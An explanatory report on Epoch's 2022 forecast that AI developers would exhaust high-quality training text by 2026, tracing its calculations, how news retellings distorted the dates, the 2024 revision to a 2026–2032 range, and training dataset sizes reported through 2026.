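# Epoch's 2022 forecast that AI would run out of high-quality text by 2026

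## What the 2022 paper forecast and how it calculated the dates

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that AI developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that gathers statistics on AI development and makes forecasts from them, published the paper in October 2022. Large language models learn to predict text by processing very large amounts of it. In the years before 2022, developers improved these models chiefly by making them bigger and, over the longer run, by giving them more text. The largest text collections by then held trillions of words, and a few researchers had started to ask whether people had written enough for the growth to continue.

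Epoch compared the data stock with the training dataset size. The data stock is the estimated total amount of a kind of data that exists and that developers could use for training. The training dataset size is the number of distinct words or images on which a developer trains a single model. Epoch counted the data as exhausted when the largest training dataset becomes as big as the stock. Training can continue after that point, but datasets can grow only as fast as people produce new material.

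The paper defines high-quality text as text that has passed some filter for usefulness: books, scientific papers, news, computer code, Wikipedia and selected web pages. Low-quality text is the general stock of text, most of it written by ordinary internet users. Epoch revised the paper in 2024 but kept the main title and the same place on the preprint server, so a citation of "the Epoch paper" can refer to either version. The dates above come from the 2022 version.

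### Why larger models need more text

The forecast relies on a finding about how best to use a training budget. Researchers measure this budget as compute, the amount of calculation that training takes, in floating-point operations (FLOP). They measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and the amount of text in tokens, the units of text a model processes, which average about 0.8 of an English word. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed budget can train a larger model only by using less text.

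*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) recommended training very large models on a "relatively modest amount of data". By its estimates, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers mostly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

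Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned the advice. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and looked for the best split of the budget in three ways. First they recorded the lowest loss (prediction error) that any model reached at each level of compute. Then they fixed nine budgets and varied the size of the model within each. Last, they fitted a formula to all the results:

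L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model because text is partly unpredictable. Increasing N shrinks only the second term, and increasing D shrinks only the third. A developer who keeps enlarging the model without adding text will therefore soon see little further reduction in loss, because the second term is already small.

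All three methods gave nearly the same result, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each with about the square root of compute. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 3.2 times the parameters and train on about 3.2 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier advice partly to its training schedules. Kaplan's group had measured losses partway through runs planned for 130 billion tokens, and such measurements make training on less text look worse than it is.

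To test the result, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test they ran, scoring 67.6% against 60.0% on a broad set of exam questions. The popular form of the resulting Chinchilla scaling law is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, and training that follows this rule is compute-optimal.

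Under the rule, larger models need much more data. By the same estimates, a model of GPT-3's size needs 3.7 trillion tokens, a model with one trillion parameters needs 21 trillion, and one with ten trillion parameters needs 216 trillion.

The ratio has held up. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by as much as 15%. They refitted the law under each reading and got about 20 tokens per parameter every time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for the lowest loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to overtrain a smaller model, using more text than the rule prescribes, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Overtraining uses up text faster than the rule implies.

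In 2022 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in a post called "chinchilla's wild implications" that training data would soon become the bottleneck for large language models. Epoch's researchers, who had already been collecting figures on the training data of notable models, took up that argument and tried to estimate when the bottleneck would arrive.

### The forecast dates

Epoch projected dataset growth in two ways. The historical projection extends the past trend in dataset sizes. The compute projection is based on how much data compute-optimal training would need, given a forecast of available compute. The table gives the median year of exhaustion for each stock, with the 90% interval in brackets.

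| Data stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 [2023.5–2025.7] | 2024.1 [2023.2–2025.3] |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 [2028.4–2039.2] | 2040.5 [2034.6–2048.9] |
| Images | 2046 [2037–2062.8] | 2038.8 [2032–2049.8] |

Both median dates for running out of high-quality text fall in 2024, one at mid-year and the other in the first weeks. "Before 2026" is the late end of the estimated range. Someone who trusted the model should have expected exhaustion in 2024 and been somewhat surprised to reach the autumn of 2025 without it.

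The 2022 paper words its date ranges inconsistently. For high-quality text, it gives "before 2026" in one place and "between 2023 and 2027" in another, and elsewhere treats exhaustion before 2027 as almost certain. The conclusion states without qualification that high-quality text "will be exhausted by 2026". The range for low-quality text is 2030–2050 in the headline forecast but 2030–2040 in the conclusion, although the compute projection has its median just after 2040. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, the 2024 summary of its revised estimate, returns to the medians and describes the earlier paper as having predicted full use of high-quality text by 2024.

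### Supply: how much text exists

No one has counted all the high-quality text in the world, so the authors built their figure from parts that they could estimate.

For scientific papers, Epoch took a count of 114 million English-language articles on the web in 2014, added 50% for later growth, and multiplied by about 6,000 words per article, which gave 0.6 to 1 trillion words. For books, it averaged two estimates, one based on the number of digital books in existence (between 10 and 30 million) and the other on annual publishing figures. A note in the appendix about one of those publishing figures reads "I don't trust this estimate". At 100,000 words per book, the result was 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words. The estimate for code was the least certain, because public archives held somewhere between 21 and 65 terabytes, much of that was stored revision history, and a "word" of code has no agreed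 meaning. Epoch settled on 0.3 to 4.2 trillion words.

Together these parts total between 1.5 and 7 trillion words. That excludes news, Wikipedia and selected web pages, which Epoch did not try to count. Books, papers and code made up 30% to 50% of the high-quality datasets then in use, so Epoch assumed they made up the same share of the whole stock and scaled up. It estimated the stock at 9 trillion words, with a range from 4.6 to 17 trillion, growing by 4–5% a year.

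The estimate depends heavily on that last step, which uses the share of web text in a 2022 dataset to set a limit on supply. That share reflected how the dataset's builders chose to mix their sources. If careful filtering could extract far more good text from the web than they were using, the stock would be proportionally larger. Epoch later revised this assumption.

For low-quality text the authors built five separate models:

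- all human speech and writing that some digital device records
- text that internet users produce, at an assumed 10,000 to 100,000 words per person each year
- output of large platforms such as YouTube and Twitter, scaled up to the whole internet
- words on websites that search engines index
- new text that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, collects each year

These text models give wide ranges, with the one for indexed websites running from 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion words. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues gave images less attention. One of their two image models counts each second of usable YouTube video as one image and adds photographs people share on social media, and the other extrapolates from a market-research estimate. In *Will we run out of ML data?*, their post of 10 November 2022 about the paper, they advise readers to treat the image figures as lower bounds.

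### Demand: how fast datasets grow

Epoch estimated that the largest language dataset contained about 2 trillion words and found that dataset sizes had doubled every 15.8 months, or grown by about 69% a year.

The starting figure may be too high. It matches the size of the text collection behind FLAN, a Google model from 2021. According to *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), the underlying model had 137 billion parameters, and its developers drew on 2.49 trillion tokens of web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, or a little under 2 trillion words. But Hoffmann and colleagues list LaMDA, the dialogue version of the same model, at only 168 billion training tokens. If that is right, the developers had collected far more text than they used to train the model, and the largest dataset in use in 2022 was closer to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.1 trillion words.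 Growth had also been uneven, since many of the biggest models of 2020–2022 were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Villalobos and colleagues had doubts about extending the trend, because past growth in datasets had relied on an "abnormally large increase in compute" that could not go on indefinitely. They therefore made a second projection.

The forecast rests on Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which extrapolates the compute used to train the largest models. That compute had doubled every six months since about 2010. Epoch assumed that spending could sustain this pace for at most another 8 to 18 years, with most of the probability towards the shorter end, after which growth would slow towards its earlier rate of one doubling about every 20 months. The median projection reaches 10^25.9 FLOP in 2025. Epoch warned that these were "projections, not predictions".

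If compute is six times parameters times tokens, and tokens are 20 times parameters, then the number of tokens is the square root of (compute / 0.3). For 10^25.9 FLOP, this gives about 16 trillion tokens, or 13 trillion words, which is more than the stock of high-quality text. Projected data use must therefore overtake the stock earlier, which is consistent with the paper's median date of 2024.1.

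Compute-optimal dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every twelve months while compute doubles every six. That is somewhat faster than the historical trend for text and much faster than the trend for images, which is roughly 25% a year in Epoch's records. The compute projection therefore moves the image date from 2046, the date based on the historical trend, to about 2039. For low-quality text, the compute projection gives a date eight years later than the historical projection does.

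### A worked example

A reader can check the historical projection for high-quality text with the paper's central figures: the largest dataset at 2 trillion words in October 2022, growing by 69% a year, and the stock at 9 trillion words, growing by 4.5% a year.

| October of | Largest dataset (trillion words) | High-quality stock (trillion words) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 2023 | 3.4 | 9.4 |
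| 2024 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 2025 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| 2026 | 16.4 | 10.7 |

The stock starts 4.5 times as large as the dataset. Each year the dataset grows by a factor of 1.69 and the stock by a factor of 1.045, so the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of 1.69/1.045, or 1.62. The dataset therefore reaches the size of the stock after ln(4.5)/ln(1.62) years, or about 3.1 years, in late 2025.

This date is more than a year later than the published median of 2024.5 and slightly outside the published interval. Epoch ran many simulations with ranges of values where the example uses single central figures, but did not explain why its median is so much earlier. The lines cross in mid-2024 with the low end of the supply range, 4.6 trillion words, and in early 2027 with the high end, 17 trillion.

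The example also shows that the date depends little on the size of the stock. Doubling the stock to 18 trillion words delays exhaustion by only about 1.4 years, because the dataset grows 62% a year relative to the stock. A stock ten times as large would last less than five years longer. This is why the historical projection could give an interval of only about eleven years for the exhaustion of low-quality text, even though Epoch knew the size of that stock very roughly and its model of indexed websites alone spans a factor of a hundred. For the same reason, Epoch could badly underestimate the supply of high-quality text and miss the date by only a few years.

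The forecast date depends at least as much on the demand figures, and it can move past 2026 without extreme changes to them. If the calculation started from Chinchilla's 1.1 trillion words, the text would run out in early 2027. If datasets doubled every two years instead of every 15.8 months, it would last five years, until autumn 2027.

### What the authors doubted

The intervals in the paper cover uncertainty about inputs, such as the size of the stock and the rate of growth, but not the chance that the model itself is wrong, which Villalobos and colleagues thought was considerable. In the November post, they say that all their conclusions rest on the "unrealistic assumptions" that the trends in using and producing data will continue and that no major innovation will let models learn more from the same amount of data.

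The authors expected the second assumption to fail. Developers had never been short of unlabelled data, the raw text and images that models learn from without human annotation, so they had little reason to use it efficiently. The authors guessed that many easy improvements remained. They cited early examples, including language models that look up passages in a database while they work and EfficientZero, a game-playing system that learned from unusually little experience. They also mentioned synthetic data, which is training data that AI models generate, but the forecast leaves it out. For high-quality text, they suggested that automatic measures could also help by picking good passages from low-quality sources.

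The model also counts each word only once, although developers can train on the same text repeatedly. The Chinchilla experiments didn't show how much repetition would help, because Hoffmann and colleagues stopped every run before it had gone through its dataset once.

Even so, Villalobos and colleagues concluded that if their assumptions were correct, data would become the main bottleneck for larger models and AI progress might slow. Separately from the dates in the table, they estimated in the post about a 20% chance that a lack of training data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. This figure is the geometric mean of probabilities given by some members of Epoch's staff, not the result of a simulation.

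## How retellings reduced the forecast to 2026

In November 2022, Villalobos and colleagues gave all three of their forecasts in one sentence and added that this "might slow down ML progress". The shorter version that spread was that AI would run out of data in 2026.

Some writers gave 2026 as the earliest likely date for running out of high-quality text, when it was the latest. Some wrote about text or data in general, and some left out the condition that existing trends continue. After Epoch revised its estimate in June 2024, writers also began to merge the two versions, since both contain the year 2026. Omitting "high-quality" made the forecast more alarming, but treating 2026 as the earliest date made the predicted shortage later.

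### "As early as 2026"

In November 2022, Tammy Xu covered the paper for MIT Technology Review in *We could run out of data to train AI language programs*. She wrote that the kinds of text developers normally use might run out "as early as 2026". Xu was otherwise careful. She quoted Villalobos, noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and explained that the line between high and low quality is fuzzy. But 2026 was the late end of Epoch's range for high-quality text, and her readers would have taken it for the early end.

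Changing "before 2026" to "as early as 2026" also made the forecast impossible to check. Readers could have checked the first wording on 1 January 2026, but the second has no end date, so exhaustion in 2027 or 2040 would fit it equally well.

Other early reports kept the ranges. *We'll Run Out of Words Before We Run Out of Oil* (Ausick, 22 December 2022) gave a range of 2030 to 2050 for all language data and quoted the paper's alternative wording for high-quality data, "between 2023 and 2027". In *Will We Have Enough Data?*, The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warned that the estimates had large margins of error and listed developments that could make them wrong.

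A blog reposted the opening of New Scientist's story of 6 January 2023 as Kowatek's *AI chatbots could hit a ceiling after 2026* (2023). The headline puts the ceiling "after 2026", but in the line beneath it the stock of linguistic data runs out "by 2026". The first sentence specifies high-quality text and gives a period of three years, which is close to Epoch's late bound. However, it describes the shortage as "stalling AI progress", where Epoch had written only of a possible slowdown. When the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk passed the story on, it changed the date to "as soon as 2026".

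### The Conversation and its copies

On 7 November 2023 The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, ran an article on the forecast with 2026 in its headline. The author, the technology law scholar Rita Matulionyte, reported the paper more accurately than most journalists had. She wrote that high-quality text would run out before 2026 "if the current AI training trends continue", and then gave the dates for low-quality text and images. She made one small error in referring to "low-quality" image data. Epoch had not divided images by quality, because its researchers did not know how to tell good unlabelled images from bad ones.

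Thirteen days later, Inquirer Technology's *Experts warn AI is running out of training data* (2023) repeated the slip, which helps show who copied from whom, and referred readers to the paper for more detail. This rewrite opens with the claim that AI systems will run out of "data for training" by 2026. It omits the condition and doesn't mention "high-quality" until the conclusion.

A second error also spread from article to article. Matulionyte wrote that ChatGPT had learned from 570 gigabytes of text, or about 300 billion words. Epoch's 2022 paper counts 200 million words to the gigabyte, which would make 570 gigabytes about 114 billion words. The 300 billion figure matches the number of tokens in GPT-3's training run. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* repeats both figures, quoting them from Singularity Hub along with a sentence identical to one of Matulionyte's.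 The Week put this next to MIT Technology Review's explanation of data quality and a date of "as soon as 2026". A reader who saw the claim in several places might have thought that several people had examined the forecast, when the later writers were largely reusing the earlier articles.

### April 2024

In early April 2024 the New York Times described how OpenAI, Google and Meta had sought more training data, and cited Epoch to explain their urgency. The trade publication HealthExec reprinted the passage, which said companies could use up the internet's high-quality data "as soon as 2026". Other outlets then shortened it. The summary at the top of Varanasi (2024), *Big Tech needs to get creative as it runs out of data*, said "all that data" would run out by 2026, though the article itself specifies high-quality data. The Daily Beast's *Meta, Google, and OpenAI Flouted Ethics to Harvest Data*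 referred instead to "publicly-available data". Both outlets also replaced "as soon as" with "by", which happened to restore 2026 as the latest date in the forecast rather than the earliest.

A week later, Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) gave a different year in its annual collection of AI statistics, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024). A feature called "Will Models Run Out of Data?" printed Epoch's full table, with the medians and intervals of both projections. The accompanying text said high-quality text would run out "by 2024", low-quality text within two decades, and images between the late 2030s and the mid-2040s.

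Stanford HAI's summary of the medians was accurate, and closer to Epoch's calculation than any of the reports that gave 2026. But the median came from 2022, and Stanford HAI published it in the year when the text was projected to run out, so an old estimate looked like a new warning about the next eight months. The intervals, which ran into 2025, appeared only in the table. The credit line, "Epoch, 2023", also made the projections look newer than they were.

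News outlets repeated the date. In The Information's *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, Stephanie Palazzolo wrote that high-quality text would probably run out "sometime this year" and that language models might soon hit a "quality wall". She then added that there was evidence of a less serious problem. Other retellings called the forecast a "Stanford study", although Stanford HAI had only reprinted it.

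On 16 April, Katyanna Quach of the news site Semafor reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that Epoch had already changed its mind (Quach, 2024). Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said a new paper was coming and that he expected enough public data to remain for training "five or six years from now", which means 2029 or 2030. Stanford HAI had given new publicity to a forecast that Epoch, one of HAI's data providers, was about to replace.

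Sevilla also told Quach that the amount of data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year, while the amount used for training was growing by 200%. That yearly tripling is far faster than the 69% annual growth in the 2022 paper. Faster growth in demand should have made the date earlier, so the later date had to come from a larger estimate of supply. Sevilla said the date had moved because Epoch was less sure than before that developers needed to train only on high-quality text.

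Quach attributes the old date to analysts first considering only high-quality text. That isn't quite right, since the 2022 paper had a separate forecast for low-quality text, with a range that began in 2030. Sevilla's new date was close to the start of that range. Readers could have learned from Stanford HAI's table that Epoch had never expected all text to run out in 2024, but few would have seen the table without the sentence about 2024 beside it.

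### Two different 2026s

The new paper, *Position: Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), forecast that the largest training datasets would match the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers overtrained their models. The year 2026 appears in both forecasts, first as the date by which high-quality text would run out and then as the start of the range for all public human-written text.

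| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Stock in question | High-quality text | All usable public text written by people |
| Estimated size | 9 trillion words | About 300 trillion tokens, or 240 trillion words |
| Range of dates | 2023 to 2025 (90% intervals) | 2026 to 2032 (80% interval) |
| Place of 2026 | Just after the late end | The early end |

Epoch's 2024 estimate is for the effective stock of text, which excludes poor text and allows for training on the same text more than once. It is more than 25 times the 2022 figure for high-quality text.

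The phrase "as early as 2026" was wrong in November 2022 but became accurate in June 2024, when Epoch published a forecast for a different and much larger stock of text. Even then, the phrase gave only the early end of the forecast range. If the 80% interval leaves equal chances on either side, Epoch put the chance of exhaustion before that range at only about 10%.

Matt O'Brien (2024) handled this well in the Associated Press story of 6 June, *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*. O'Brien gave the range in the second sentence and explained further down that Epoch's earlier working paper had forecast "a more imminent 2026 cutoff of high-quality text data". O'Brien also quoted Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist outside Epoch, who doubted that developers needed ever larger models. Publishers presented the story differently. The American broadcaster PBS put "as early as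 2026" in its headline, which was correct but left out the other six years. The Star (2024) ran the story as *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, with no date in the headline. Fortune (2024) illustrated it with a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a caption about a bottleneck that could hurt the company "in the near future".

Four days later The Washington Times (2024) kept the condition but reduced the range to a single date, reporting that language models might run out of fresh data "by 2026". This turned the earliest date in the range into a deadline. Xu had made the opposite change in MIT Technology Review, turning a latest date into an earliest one.

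Live Science's *AI models could devour all of the internet's written knowledge by 2026* mixes the 2022 and 2024 forecasts most thoroughly. Its headline presents the early end of the range as a deadline and extends the forecast to everything written on the internet. Ben Turner's article gives the full range, 2026 to 2032, but presents three further dates as results of the 2024 study: high-quality information gone before 2032, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and images between 2030 and 2060. The last two come from the 2022 paper. Turner quotes Matulionyte's article and uses the same figures for ChatGPT's training text, so the old dates may have come from there. Combining the dates makes little sense because the 2024 estimate already includes the ordinary web text that the 2022 paper called low-quality.

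Readers who reached Turner's interview with Villalobos, however, would have found little support for the headline and several conditions that most reports left out. Villalobos expected relative stagnation if models used up all the available data and nobody found ways to learn more from it. He also thought that leading companies would quite likely have enough data until the end of the decade if they managed to train on private data and it proved as useful as public text.

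The claim is also harder to check now because the 2022 and 2024 versions of the paper share an address on the preprint server, so a link to the 2022 paper opens the 2024 text by default. In 2023, Inquirer Technology linked to the paper to support a forecast about high-quality text. Readers who follow that link today reach an abstract that gives 2026 to 2032 for public text in general and has no forecast for images. They may well see the year 2026 and conclude that the article was right. Writers can prevent this by naming the year of the version they cite, or by citing the 2024 paper from the conference proceedings, where it has its own entry.

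### How the claim circulates now

Stanford HAI updated its account a year after the April episode, in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The blogger Nils Durner quotes the new passage, which gives an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 and describes this as differing "slightly" from the earlier forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The new dates are two to eight years later and apply to a different stock of data, so "slightly" understates the change. Readers could easily mistake the two forecasts for successive estimates of the same thing.

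Some writers don't name a source. Aaron Snoswell, of the Queensland University of Technology, cites "some estimates" that human-written text might run out "as soon as 2026". That date fits the early end of the 2024 range, but without a named study or a range, readers cannot tell which version of the forecast Snoswell meant.

Two pieces from 2026 apply the old category, high-quality text, to the newer range of dates, 2026 to 2032. A Data Stewards essay about Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which again included the feature on running out of data, warns that access to high-quality human text and web data could end "as early as sometime between 2026 and 2032". *AI's Data Drought*, a newsletter of 1 June 2026, attributes to Epoch AI the view that "high-quality public text" could run out between those years.

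Calling the text in the 2024 estimate "high-quality" is partly justified, because Epoch excluded poor text from it. But readers who remember the 2022 categories will take the term in its narrower sense and assume that developers could still use a much larger stock of ordinary web text once the high-quality text ran out. The 2024 estimate had already counted the usable part of that stock.

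## Why Epoch moved the date, and how large training datasets became

In their 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues put the median year for exhaustion at 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. They estimated the effective stock of text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. This stock was larger than in the 2022 forecast, which more than offset faster growth in datasets, now estimated at about 140% a year.

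### A new count of the stock

This time Epoch started with the indexed web (the pages that search engines list) instead of books, papers and code, and narrowed that down to the text worth training on.

To estimate the size of Google's index, Villalobos and colleagues chose 100 words and compared how often each one appears in a large sample of web pages with the number of results Google reports for it. For example, if a word appears on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The median of their estimates was also about 250 billion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token is about four bytes, so the index holds somewhat more than 400 trillion tokens. When they simulated the uncertainty in each input, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

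They then judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance, and that reusing text would multiply its value by two to five. Values near the middle of those ranges give 510 × 0.2 × 3, or about 300 trillion. The headline figure therefore represents roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of good text, each used about three times.

### Filtered web text

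The main evidence for counting so much web text came from *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023). They wanted to know whether a good model could be trained on web pages alone, and cited Epoch's 2022 forecast as one reason.

Penedo and colleagues started with Common Crawl and extracted the main text of each page, leaving out menus and advertisements. They kept only pages in English, used simple rules to remove spam and repetitive pages, and deleted near-identical documents and exactly matching passages of more than 50 tokens. These steps removed nearly 90% of the original documents. The remaining text came to 5 trillion tokens, almost half of what Epoch had estimated in 2022 for all high-quality text, even though they had deliberately left out Wikipedia and other standard curated sources.

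To compare sources, they trained models that differed only in their training text and averaged each model's accuracy over six tasks. The Pile is a popular curated collection that includes books and technical papers, and C4 is an older set of filtered web pages.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters, 27 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb before filtering and deduplication | 52.7% | 57.4% |
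| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Models trained on web text did slightly worse than models trained on The Pile before the web text was cleaned, and better afterward. Penedo and colleagues also trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb, which matched GPT-3 models on a wider set of tasks.

Part of the gap came from duplicates in The Pile. When Penedo and colleagues cleaned The Pile with their own methods, the smaller model's score rose from 53.4% to 55.2%, only one point below its score with RefinedWeb. The experiments therefore support the conclusion that well-filtered web text can replace curated text, at least in models of this size, but not that web pages are better than books. Epoch needed only the first conclusion, and Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of high-quality text about fivefold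 as a result.

### Using the same text again

The 2022 model had counted each word once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), whose results had circulated since 2023, measured how much a language model gains from training on repeated text. Their experiments varied the amount of repetition and compute, using up to 900 billion training tokens and models of up to 9 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of compute, up to four passes over the same text gave nearly the same loss as an equal amount of new text. A developer with 3 trillion good tokens could therefore train on 12 trillion with little loss of quality. Beyond four passes, the gains shrink, and eventually extra compute adds nothing.

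Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a formula for the effective size of a repeated dataset, meaning the amount of new text that would produce an equally good model in one pass. According to Villalobos and colleagues, the formula implies that repetition can multiply a dataset's effective size by at most 3 to 15. They cut the upper figure to 5 because developers normally make one to four passes and reaching 15 would waste a lot of compute.

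This correction is less secure than the one for web text. The largest models in the experiments had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and Penedo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with more than 100 billion parameters performed worse after only a few repeats of their training data. The formula also allows for diminishing returns but not for overfitting, where a model learns its training text so closely that it gets worse at predicting new text, which happens sooner in larger models. Even so, the date doesn't depend heavily on repetition. If reuse had no value, the effective stock would be about 100 trillion tokens, and with datasets growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, exhaustion would come about 15 months earlier.

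Applying Epoch's two multipliers to its old figure of about 10 trillion tokens gives between 100 and 250 trillion, a little less than the new estimate of 300 trillion. The multipliers roughly explain the change, but Epoch calculated the new estimate separately, from its count of the web.

### How overtraining brings the date forward

The median of 2028 assumes compute-optimal training. With compute C, a developer who overtrains a model, using k times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, needs this many tokens:

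D = √(20k × C / 6)

Data use therefore rises with the square root of k. At five times the ratio, a developer needs 2.2 times as much text, an increase that takes about 11 months at Epoch's growth rate. At 100 times the ratio, the developer needs ten times as much, which takes about two years and seven months. This is why Villalobos and colleagues moved the date to 2027 for overtraining by a factor of 5 and to 2025 for a factor of 100.

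Both factors came from a simple model of a profit-maximising developer, in which overtraining is more profitable when demand responds more strongly to price and quality. Epoch thought a factor of 5 was reasonable for the largest models. Meta had already gone further with Llama 3, using about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio for the 70-billion-parameter version and nearly 100 times for the 8-billion-parameter version.

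Small models can have very high ratios of training tokens to parameters without using much of the stock. Training on 300 trillion tokens at 100 times the compute-optimal ratio would take about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's database of dataset sizes puts the training compute of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a heavily overtrained model from 2025, at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fiftieth of that. Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta previewed in April 2025, used 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP and 30 trillion tokens, or about five times the compute-optimal ratio, counting only the parameters that are active for each token. For the stock to run out in 2025, as in the extreme case, developers would have had to overtrain their largest models as heavily as their small ones.

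### The 2022 forecast against the datasets of 2024

In 2022, Epoch estimated the stock of high-quality text at 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. If the stock grew as expected, it would have reached 12 trillion tokens by early 2024. In March 2024, the software company Databricks released DBRX, which it had reportedly trained on 12 trillion tokens. Llama 3 followed in April with 15 trillion. By the 2022 paper's definition, high-quality text therefore ran out in spring 2024, between the paper's two median dates of 2024.1 and 2024.5.

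Epoch's forecast of how fast training datasets would grow held up well and was, if anything, too low. Its central figures for the historical trend imply that the largest dataset would have about 7 trillion tokens in October 2024, but Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had already reached 18 trillion by September, according to Epoch AI. The projection based on compute was closer, implying about 16 trillion tokens for 2025.

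The supply estimate was too low. If developers had used up the high-quality text, their datasets could then have grown by only 4–5% a year, unless they turned to worse material. Instead, training datasets grew from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 to 36 trillion for Qwen3 in about a year. Some of the added text might have counted as low-quality in 2022, but better filters had also let more of the web qualify as high-quality, which Epoch's narrow estimate had not allowed for.

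The supposed exhaustion of high-quality text by mid-2024 also doesn't mean that AI companies had used every good book and paper. It is only a comparison of sizes, and a dataset of 15 trillion tokens can consist mostly of web pages while leaving out a large part of the world's books. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's researchers used one of their models to read the text in a large number of PDF-like documents, then refined the output. A year after the supposed exhaustion, this gave them what they call high-quality text "amounting to trillions" of tokens, which their earlier datasets had lacked.

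### Datasets in 2025 and 2026

Many developers still publish their training totals. *Kimi K2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) report totals for models from two leading Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) cover models from two smaller developers, and Microsoft AI (2026) and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cover two American models. The last column of the table compares each total with Epoch's 300 trillion.

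| Model | Date | Training tokens (trillions) | Share of 300 trillion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 | 10% | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 | 12% | *Qwen3 Technical Report* |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 5% | *Kimi K2* |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | 8% | Epoch AI |
| Solar Open | January 2026 | 19.7 | 7% | *Solar Open Technical Report* |
| Trinity Large | February 2026 | 17 | 6% | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
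| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 33 | 11% | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 | 10% | Microsoft AI |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | 4% | *Motif 3* |

None of these models was trained on close to the full effective stock. Even if the stock is only 100 trillion tokens, the low end of Epoch's interval, Qwen3 used about a third of that amount.

The totals only approximate the amount of distinct human-written text, and most of the discrepancies inflate them. Some include synthetic data. The *synthetic pretraining tracker*, an online list of models trained partly or wholly on generated text, puts the synthetic part of Trinity Large's dataset at more than 8 of its 17 trillion tokens. Solar Open's developers generated 4.5 trillion tokens. Some totals may also count the same text several times. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists each source's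 original size, the number of passes over it and the resulting total, but few headline figures come with that breakdown. Llama 4's data also included images and video.

Tokens vary in length, so a text's token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits it into tokens. Motif 3's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, and its developers estimate that other tokenizers would split the text it counts as 12.5 trillion tokens into more than 15 trillion. In 2024, Epoch expected common tokenizers to give similar counts.

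MAI-Thinking-1 is the most useful comparison for the 2022 estimate, because Microsoft used no synthetic data in this stage of training and tried to remove AI-generated text from what it collected. Its 30 trillion tokens come from web pages, code, books, academic papers, news and other human-written sources, some of them licensed. That is more than twice the high-quality text that would be available in 2026 under Epoch's 2022 figures.

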